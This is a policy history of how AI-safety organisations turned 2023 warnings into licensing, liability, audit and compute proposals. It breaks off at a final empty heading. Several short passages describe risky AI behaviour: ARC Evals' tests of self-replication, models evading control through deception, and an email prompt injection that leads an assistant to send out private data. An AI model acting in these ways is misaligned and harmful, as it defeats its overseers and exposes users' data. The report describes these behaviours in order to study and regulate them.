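# How policy organisations turned warnings of AI catastrophe into government proposals in 2023

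## The 2023 warnings and the organisations behind them

In 2023 two public statements warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction, signed by hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures.

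No government could have enacted either text as it stood. But FLI and CAIS also gave officials more specific advice, as did three smaller or quieter groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ARC Evals, now called METR. Between them they proposed licences for developers, oversight of computing power, tests for dangerous abilities, written safety policies from companies and an international summit.

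### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, which is software that learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text and can then answer questions, write code and do some reasoning. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and to do so publicly and in a way that others could verify. It added that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

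The signatories argued that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. FLI also wanted policymakers to introduce new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. It described each measure in roughly a phrase, then expanded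 on some of them in a policy brief in April.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI charities. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) stresses that the request concerned only the few companies able to train giant models, not AI research in general or products already on the market.

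Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Other signatories included Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees.

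The number of signatures is uncertain. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) gave the early figure on 29 March. Two days later, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) gave a figure of more than 30,000, but the institute's 5 May copy of the letter has 27,565. The letter had leaked before its planned release and people had added false names, so later checks may account for the drop. By September the institute was again giving a figure above 30,000.

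Some critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Kahn quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whose work FLI had cited in the letter's first footnote. She objected that the harms were about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had never been about AI that was "too powerful". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

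### The extinction statement

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* agreed only that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. In a preamble more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each would know that the others did too. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming odd.

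This time the heads of the leading labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who shares the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter* a week later.

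Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, signed both texts. FLI's letter specified an action, its duration and a list of policies, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement only named a priority. CAIS separately backed several specific policies the following week. It later described its statement, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risks, and FLI's letter as a call for a pause.

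That difference probably explains much of why the signatories differed. FLI believed that the labs wanted a pause and that only competition kept them from it. Yet a chief executive who signed the letter would have been promising to stop work for six months, whereas signing the statement involved no specific commitment.

### The five organisations

FLI was founded in 2014 by a group including Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It campaigns publicly and advises governments, and its work covers AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its newsletter had more than 25,000 subscribers in March 2023, and the institute now has more than 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe.

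CAIS is younger, having opened in San Francisco in 2022. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher. The organisation divides its work into research, "field-building" (bringing new people into the subject) and advocacy. Its weekly newsletter explains AI and AI safety to readers without a technical background.

CLTR is a think tank in London that advises mainly the British government. It covers extreme risks from AI, extreme biological risks and how governments manage risk in general, according to Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Both founders had been British government officials. Angus Mercer had run external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven departments, most recently the Cabinet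 Office, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

GovAI is the most academic of the five. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its staff write research papers and policy memos and train newcomers, 24 of whom took part in its three-month fellowships in 2023. It spent $3.9 million that year and had 25 people by May 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023*.

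Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and started ARC Evals alone to test AI models, because she believed a neutral outside body should develop such tests. The project began as part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI-safety organisation, and in December 2023 became a separate non-profit in Berkeley, California, called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It had 20 employees in March 2024 (Henshall, 2024, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*), and by then had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

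### Frontier AI, compute, evaluations and licences

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, those that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. In a 2023 paper, researchers from GovAI and elsewhere gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and it is difficult to keep the abilities from spreading.

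"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations. PaLM, Google's largest language model in mid-2023, took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute noted that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. Although it is only a proxy, it is practical for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A "compute threshold" is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

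In this debate, an evaluation usually tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to release a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. ARC Evals began by testing for self-replication, meaning whether a model could earn money, acquire more computing resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The testers helped the model as much as they could, with better prompts, extra tools and additional training on the skills involved. If it still came nowhere near success, they could be fairly confident that it would not succeed on its own outside the test. This inference weakens as models improve, Barnes told Henshall, because the gap between failing and succeeding narrows.

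Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing certain models. This goes further than a duty to register or report, which only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who, under the version FLI was recommending by September 2023, would have to show that a system was "safe, secure, and ethical" before deploying it.

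### What turns a warning into a proposal

In 2023, governments had heard the warnings but did not know what to do about them. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its report that leading institutions felt pressure to act, but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". To turn a concern into a rule, an official needs a proposal that specifies who must act, what they must do, when the duty begins and how it will be enforced.

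Suppose a law required any company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute to give its test results to a named agency before release, and let the agency fine companies that did not. The law would specify whom it covers, what they must do, who enforces it and what the penalty is, even if people disagreed about the compute threshold, the tests or the fine. Without the threshold, it would cover either every hobbyist or nobody, and without the fine, compliance would be voluntary.

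The extinction statement has none of the four parts. It calls for making the risk a "global priority" but does not identify any company for a minister to contact. The pause letter names the AI labs as its actors and gives them a duty to stop training for at least six months. Its trigger is weaker because the letter contains no measure of a model's power, as Kahn observed on the day he reported it. Two days later, FLI suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but gave no number. Enforcement is weaker still. The letter calls for a verifiable pause but gives no method of verification. It also calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs will not stop, but specifies no agency, legal power or penalty. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the pause, argued that there was no realistic way to implement it without government enforcement.

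The letter's list of policies is less detailed. "Liability for AI-caused harm", for instance, indicates roughly when someone should pay, but not whether that should be the developer, the seller or the user.

A proposal can have all four parts and still be bad, and a warning may succeed by prompting officials to look for proposals.

### Main events of 2023

- **22 March:** FLI dated the pause letter; the press reported it a week later.
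- **March:** The British government published a white paper on AI that put no new legal duties on developers, as the University of York (2023) noted.
- **April:** FLI published its policy brief.
- **30 May:** CAIS published the extinction statement.
- **21 July:** The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Eight more companies joined on 12 September.
- **21 September:** FLI marked six months since the letter with the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).
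- **26 September:** ARC Evals, now METR, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, a developer's written commitment that names the capabilities at which it must add protections or stop scaling.
- **30 October:** President Biden signed an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November:** The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **4 December:** ARC Evals became METR.
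- **6 December:** US senators met invited experts at a closed forum on catastrophic risks from AI.

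## The first lists of demands after the statements

The pause letter set out its policies in a single paragraph. Three weeks later, FLI expanded them into seven recommendations for governments in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a 14-page brief dated 12 April. In June, after the extinction statement, CAIS endorsed proposals that other groups had already written. CLTR followed in August with a briefing for British officials that it produced with a security research centre.

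FLI's demand for liability does best on the four-part test of actor, duty, trigger and enforcement. Most of the other demands omit the trigger, the penalty or both.

### Policymaking in the Pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered its brief to governments "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". The labs did not heed it, and on 30 May *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". A minister who thought the pause foolish could still adopt any of the brief's seven recommendations, which probably widened its audience. FLI still wanted a pause. It conceded that governments might need more than six months to carry out the recommendations, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they worked.

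FLI made seven recommendations. It wanted accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before release, and it wanted governments to make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment. The other five recommendations dealt with agencies, liability, leaks, research funding and AI-generated content.

FLI borrowed its design for the agencies from the economist Anton Korinek, who had published it in 2021 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Korinek's agency would follow progress in AI and set the threshold above which it oversaw a system, perhaps by compute or by the number of people affected. It would require impact assessments and reports from advanced developers and audit the results. Auditors of a biomedical research system, for instance, would check whether it could help create new pathogens. The agency would have the authority to act on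 the risks it found, and would publish general lessons for workers, consumers and other developers. FLI added a duty to keep records of safety incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person.

Under this design, the agency would decide most of the questions that the brief leaves open. This is sensible in a fast-moving field because an agency can usually revise a threshold faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But the brief contains no numbers or penalties, so legislators would have to decide how much power to give the agency before they knew which companies it would affect. The United States had no such agency in April 2023, though Representative Ted Lieu had announced a bill for a commission that would work towards one.

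The liability recommendation is the most specific of the seven. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company is liable if its product caused the harm, even if it was careful. FLI wanted strict liability, at a minimum, for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to perform critical functions. It also wanted "joint and several" liability where a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised another company's use of its system, which would let a victim recover the whole loss from either company.

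Suppose a travel firm builds a booking assistant on a general-purpose model, and the assistant sends a customer's money to a fraudster. Under FLI's rule, the customer could sue the model's developer without having to show any fault in its testing. FLI argued that ordinary liability rules are poorly suited to such cases because developers do not fully understand how their systems behave, and because customers use them in ways nobody foresaw.

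The proposal passes the four-part test. The developer must pay, the duty begins when harm occurs, and the courts enforce it. The proposal is vaguer about harm to "communities, and society", where it is unclear who would sue or how a judge would measure the loss. Liability also applies only after the harm is done. The damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter one than to deter a small accident. One contributor to *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, an online discussion of the brief, pointed to the writer Jason Crawford's suggestion of combining liability with insurance, so that a developer would pay for its risks through premiums before any harm occurred.

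The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also did not clearly separate strict liability from negligence. It wanted to impose a cost on companies for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence, whereas strict liability applies however diligent the company was. FLI later separated the two in more detailed recommendations linked to the US Senate's AI roadmap. It argued that reasonable care cannot remove risks that nobody can anticipate, so strict liability would cover only the most advanced general-purpose systems. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise.

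FLI's recommendation on leaks came from the case of LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had restricted access. In early March 2023 the model appeared on the internet, where anyone could copy it, and Meta had still not identified the leaker when FLI published its brief. FLI wanted governments to require a watermark inside the model. A developer can write identifying information into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or train the model to respond in a recognisable way to particular inputs. If each recipient's copy has a different mark, the developer can trace a leaked copy to its recipient and take legal action.

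Watermarking might deter a leaker, but it would not get the model back. A commenter in the same online discussion asked, "What could Meta do if LLaMa had been watermarked?" FLI had promised measures to "prevent and track" leaks, but a watermark mainly helps track them. Prevention would need better security at the labs. FLI noted that the labs' defences were often inadequate but recommended no security standard here. It also exempted no models from the watermarking requirement, which, read literally, would apply even to a student's project.

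FLI wanted much more public funding for research on alignment (getting systems to act as their designers intend), reliability in unexpected conditions, and methods of explaining how a model reaches its outputs. It contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated total of about 100 full-time AI safety researchers, which it thought was probably a lower bound. FLI did not say how much governments should spend overall, but it recommended that if they set up national AI labs, as a taskforce established by Congress had proposed for the United States, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects.

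The last recommendation called for research and standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether online content was synthetic or altered. It also called for more "bot-or-not" laws, like the one California enacted in 2018, which require disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot. FLI worried that a chatbot might covertly recommend whichever airline or drug earned its owner the most, so it wanted companies to disclose such conflicts of interest and, ideally, to design systems that put the user first.

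FLI proposed a stricter rule for lawyers, financial advisers and others with a legal duty of loyalty to their clients. Before relying on an AI system, they would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that its behaviour would meet the same duty, or be liable for any breach. This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it is hard to see how an adviser could meet it when even the system's developer cannot fully explain its behaviour.

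The commenter who doubted the watermark called the brief "far from shovel-ready" but thought some of its directions were reasonable. That seems fair, because except on liability, a legislative drafter would have had to supply most of the thresholds and all of the penalties.

### What the Center for AI Safety backed

CAIS's statement did not commit its signatories to any policy, so lab chiefs, philosophers and pandemic scientists could all sign it without agreeing on who should pay to reduce the risk. But officials who were persuaded by it had no next step to take.

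The Future of Life Institute had not written the statement, but it published recommendations to go with it on the same day. Several went beyond the April brief. The institute now wanted international agreements modelled on the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, an intergovernmental body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and licensing of the most powerful systems. It also wanted to ban open-source publication of these systems unless they met especially strict safety and ethics requirements.

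The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its own, more modest list about a week later. The one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses three measures that other people had designed mainly for the harms AI was already causing. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies AI's effects on society. AI Now argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers with a standard legal disclaimer. It also wanted regulators to examine such models throughout their development, including the choice of data, rather than look only at finished products. The third measure, human oversight, came from the European Union's draft AI Act and meant that a person should be able to override a harmful decision by a high-risk system.

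The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that the same rules would improve safety both now and in the future. In its newsletter, it gave the example of liability, which could cover anything from copyright infringement to helping someone make a chemical weapon. CAIS hoped to build a broad coalition with AI ethics researchers, some of whom had attacked the pause letter for focusing on the wrong problems.

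The overlap has limits. CAIS justified oversight of training data with the familiar concerns about bias and copyright, then added that oversight would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Someone who supports data rules so that artists get paid may not want those rules to slow research. Human oversight also works better for some dangers than for others. An official can overrule an unfair decision about a benefit claim, but may never notice a harmful decision by a system that deceives its operators.

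The three endorsements would make developers answerable, but they include no threshold, agency or penalty. CAIS promised to publish its own recommendations soon. It continued to pursue liability through its advocacy arm, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have clarified when developers were liable for critical harms to public safety. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

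CAIS soon had a chance to be more specific. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Department of Commerce, had opened a consultation the day after the date on FLI's brief. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) invited comments until 12 June on how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Its 34 questions covered topics including audits, certification and licensing.

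The Center for AI Safety supported licensing in its comment, though its one-page list had not included it. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #12* said a licensing system could reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners on safety. Sam Altman had already recommended a licensing agency to the Senate the month before.

CAIS's comment was one of more than 1,440 that NTIA received. About 175 came from organisations or from people writing in an institutional capacity, and industry supplied nearly half of those. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) discusses requiring independent evaluation and certification or licensing before release "in some cases". With so many comments, it would be difficult to trace that passage to CAIS.

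### The briefing for British policymakers

CLTR was writing for a government that was already interested in AI. By August 2023 the UK government had published a white paper favouring light regulation, but the prime minister regularly mentioned AI safety and a global summit was being prepared. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) traced this mixed message to a lack of clarity about what the risks were. Two of the five authors worked at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The other three worked for or with CLTR, including its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone.

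They sorted risks by the stage at which each arises. During design, training and testing, a developer may misuse personal data, leave a model open to theft or produce a model with dangerous abilities. Once people start using the system, accidents and malicious uses become possible. As AI spreads through society over the longer term, it may displace workers, entrench discrimination or concentrate wealth and power, even if no particular system fails.

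Janjeva and colleagues sorted risks this way because problems get harder to fix as a model moves from development to use. A developer can deal with a model's ability to deceive people before release, but afterwards anyone with access may exploit it. For the same reason, they argued against relying on separate rules for hospitals, banks and other sectors. If nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model, rules for each sector will miss some of them, and the government needs rules for the model itself. Their argument did not rely on the risk of extinction, and they thought it was often more constructive to classify risks by something other than whether they were existential.

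Their nine main recommendations have three aims:

- **To see what is happening**, the government should expand developers' reporting to regulators, collect and analyse AI incidents, and measure trends such as job displacement.
- **To spread good practice**, it should promote training methods that protect privacy, work with industry and civil society on checks before and after release, and coordinate efforts to watermark AI-generated content.
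- **To make companies comply**, it should invest in ways for developers to demonstrate that their systems are trustworthy, draw "red lines" around critical infrastructure, and explore licensing, registration and liability.

The red lines are the clearest of these demands. They would bar autonomous agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks towards a goal, from controlling functions such as the power supply or the nuclear deterrent. But the proposal was only to put this rule into policy documents or codes of practice, with no means of enforcing it.

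Elsewhere the recommendations are to "promote", "explore" and "co-develop", and nearly all of them are for the government to carry out. Janjeva and colleagues warned that a full licensing system might take many years to build. They suggested starting with a register of who was training the most sophisticated language models, but gave no threshold for registration and no penalty for failing to register. On liability, they cited a proposed EU directive that would let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. That would help victims who cannot inspect the system, but it is a smaller change than FLI's strict liability.

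The briefing is therefore weaker than FLI's brief by the four-part test, but it may have suited its readers better. The British government had just chosen not to legislate, and officials could start reporting schemes and incident collection without an Act of Parliament, at least on a voluntary basis. Even some of the milder proposals were difficult to carry out. NTIA later listed the obstacles to watermarking AI content: getting open-source models to include watermarks, agreeing on a common standard, and stopping people from removing the marks.

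### Who asked for what

"Our letter wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies," Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told its readers in September 2023. The pause letter had indeed covered all seven topics in the April brief, including watermarks to trace leaked models, but the brief added details such as strict liability, Korinek's design and the 25% share for safety research. The brief also dropped one of the letter's requests, for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, although CLTR and CETaS took up the subject again, proposing to track job losses and consider redistribution.

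The demands for incident records, human control and licensing were new after the letter. The demand for a register of developers was only partly new, since the letter had already called for tracking highly capable systems. A dash in the table means the organisation did not make that demand in the documents described above.

| Demand | Pause letter (March) | FLI (April–May) | CAIS (June) | CLTR and CETaS (August) |
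|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | Compulsory before release | – | Encourage more auditors |
| Compute | Track large pools | Risk assessment before access | – | Report amount used in training |
| National AI agency | Yes | Yes, on Korinek's design | – | – |
| Liability | Yes, without details | Strict, for developers | No escape by disclaimer | Explore |
| Leaked models | Watermarks | Compulsory watermarks | – | – |
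| Safety research funding | Yes | 25% of any national AI lab | – | Redirect public research money |
| Labels for AI content | Watermarks | Standards and chatbot disclosure | – | Coordinate watermarking |
| Economic disruption | Institutions to cope | – | – | Track job losses |
| Incident records | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Human control | – | – | Power to override | Red lines for infrastructure |
| Licensing | – | Yes, from 30 May | Yes, in NTIA comment | Explore, with a register first |

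## Licensing of the most capable AI models

FLI and CAIS both publicly supported licensing within two weeks of the extinction statement. On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of what a licence might involve and how a government could regulate the most advanced models. CLTR presented the paper in Downing Street.

The paper has 24 authors. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other three were Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Anton Korinek, the economist whose design for an AI agency FLI had borrowed in April. A Microsoft researcher was among the remaining 18. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

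### Which models, and why they need their own rules

Anderljung and colleagues limited frontier AI to foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. This excludes narrow systems, such as one that only searches for toxic molecules. They thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better, because the harm is easier to foresee.

"Frontier AI Regulation" listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, launching catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. No model appeared to have such capabilities in mid-2023. The paper covered models that "could" be dangerous so that some duties would begin before anyone knew whether a new model had these capabilities.

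They admitted that this was too imprecise for a statute. They suggested that a regulator might start with a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some of them preferred rules covering any attempt to push general capabilities beyond those of existing models, because a regulator could apply them without first judging how dangerous a model might be.

"Frontier AI Regulation" begins its case for special rules with what it calls the unexpected capabilities problem, which is that a developer can release a dangerous model without knowing it. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others disputed whether the jumps were real. Users also discover abilities after release. They found,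 for instance, that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to a model. Users find prompts that get round its restrictions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may follow them and send out its owner's private data. Some misuse also looks just like ordinary use, since a model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda.

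Proliferation is another problem. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Models also spread through open release, theft and imitation. Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the result was not as good as the original.

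If all three problems are real, separate rules for each sector come too late, as Whittlestone and her co-authors also argued in CLTR's August briefing.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Governments would organise the writing of safety standards, with AI researchers, ethicists, academics and consumer representatives taking part. Regulators would be able to see what developers were doing through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Compliance would be secured through voluntary certification, penalties from a supervisory authority or licences. Anderljung and colleagues expected voluntary measures to be insufficient.

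"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested four minimum standards. A developer would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it did what its users and developer intended. Outside experts would also test the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly. A common protocol would set out how the results should affect the decision about release. After release, the developer would keep looking for new risks, perhaps with a lighter assessment every three months.

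The release protocol is the most concrete of the four and uses examples from biology. A chatbot that answered school-level questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could digest the scientific literature without producing new insights would leave more doubt about its risks, so the developer might limit who could obtain the model's parameters and monitor it for a year. A model that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own, the developer should keep it secure, not release it, and consider deleting it.

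### How a licence would work

Licensing would require developers to meet standards like these before they act. Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a government could require a licence.

Before deploying a finished model, the developer would have to show the regulator that the model met the standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. The developer would keep the licence only as long as it complied.

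A licence to train a model would have to depend mainly on the company's practices, because there would be no model to test yet. The company might have to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each training run. The authors thought deployment licences alone might be inadequate, because thieves can take a model before its release, and a company's staff and paid testers use it before the public does. Some companies may also never release a model, and instead sell the inventions it helps them make.

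Approval at such an early stage is unusual, but the paper cites American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. People who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

Unlike registration or safety standards, licensing makes a company wait for permission before it releases a model. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a nerve agent. Under a registration law, the company must tell the government that the model exists but may still release it the next day. Under a law that sets safety standards and punishes breaches, release is illegal, but the regulator acts only afterwards, when other people may already have copies.

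Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to fine developers, publicise their breaches and, in egregious cases, exclude them from the market. The prospect of a fine will deter many companies, but a fine cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### How firmly the authors backed licensing

Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend that governments introduce licences immediately. They thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023.

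Three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, were just as tentative in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for GovAI. They wrote that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements", but listed whether licensing was warranted and feasible at that point as an open question. In *Paper launch*, a post from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the centre's contributor to the paper was a little firmer, giving a personal view that frontier development would probably need some form of licensing. The post still put reporting duties and better tests first, as things governments could begin at once.

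After his May testimony to the Senate, Sam Altman's public support for licensing was stronger than the support expressed in a paper that several OpenAI researchers had helped to write.

The proposal was cautious because tests for dangerous capabilities were immature and a premature rule might be hard to change. Licensing also depends on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, licensing a handful of companies would achieve little, and governments would have to concentrate on how people used AI and on defending against attacks. Companies might move to countries with looser rules, although a government could reduce the incentive by regulating which models people within its borders may use. A corrupt or authoritarian government might abuse its power over who builds AI. The proposal also left open which agency should hold that power.

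### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Two months later, two US senators listed licensing first in an outline for a national AI law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where Altman had testified. Their outline of about a page, available in full as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

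The senators did not cite *Frontier AI Regulation* and may have got the idea of licensing elsewhere. In June, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had told a House committee that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software". The senators' text and the paper overlap most on the conditions for a licence.

| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Blumenthal and Hawley (September) |
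|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models that could severely endanger the public | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| Stage | Deployment, and possibly training | Not specified |
| Conditions | Risk assessment, outside testing, release protocol, monitoring | Risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, incident reporting |
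| Regulator | Left open | A new independent oversight body, perhaps alongside state attorneys general |
| Enforcement | Publicity, fines, exclusion from the market, loss of licence | Audits, action by the oversight body, private lawsuits |
| Protection against capture | Independent expertise, cooling-off periods, job rotation | Strong conflict-of-interest rules |
| Disclosure | Mainly to regulators | Also to users, researchers and a public database |
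| Exports | – | Limits on transfers to China, Russia and other countries |
| Consumers | – | Human review of decisions, control over personal data, limits on AI for children |

The senators proposed licensing a much wider range of systems. They named GPT-4, which was already on the market, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had worried that licensing existing systems would be excessive. They also included facial recognition, which falls outside the paper's definition. A broad law might attract support from people who cared more about civil rights than about pandemics, but it would also give many more companies a reason to oppose it.

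It is also unclear whether the senators wanted a licence in the strict sense. Their clause is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime", but it says companies "should be required to register" and then refers to "licensing requirements" that depend on testing and risk management. *Frontier AI Regulation* had two contributors from the law firm Akin Gump, but the firm's note on the framework, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), describes this part simply as a duty to register.

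The senators went further than the paper on liability. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had left the role of liability as a question for later, but the senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. *Oversight of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted that this could allow a spate of lawsuits.

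The framework is more complete than most of the 2023 demands in setting out who must act, what they must do, when the duty applies and how it is enforced. Its main gap is that the senators did not define a "sophisticated" model, so it is unclear which models would need a licence. They also did not set a penalty for going ahead without one.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing law followed, probably partly because the senators had postponed the hardest drafting. Congress still had to settle the threshold, the tests and the powers of the new body. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in July that no robust set of tests existed, so an agency that opened in 2024 would have had little basis for refusing a licence.

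The politics later turned against regulation as well. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress followed.

### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

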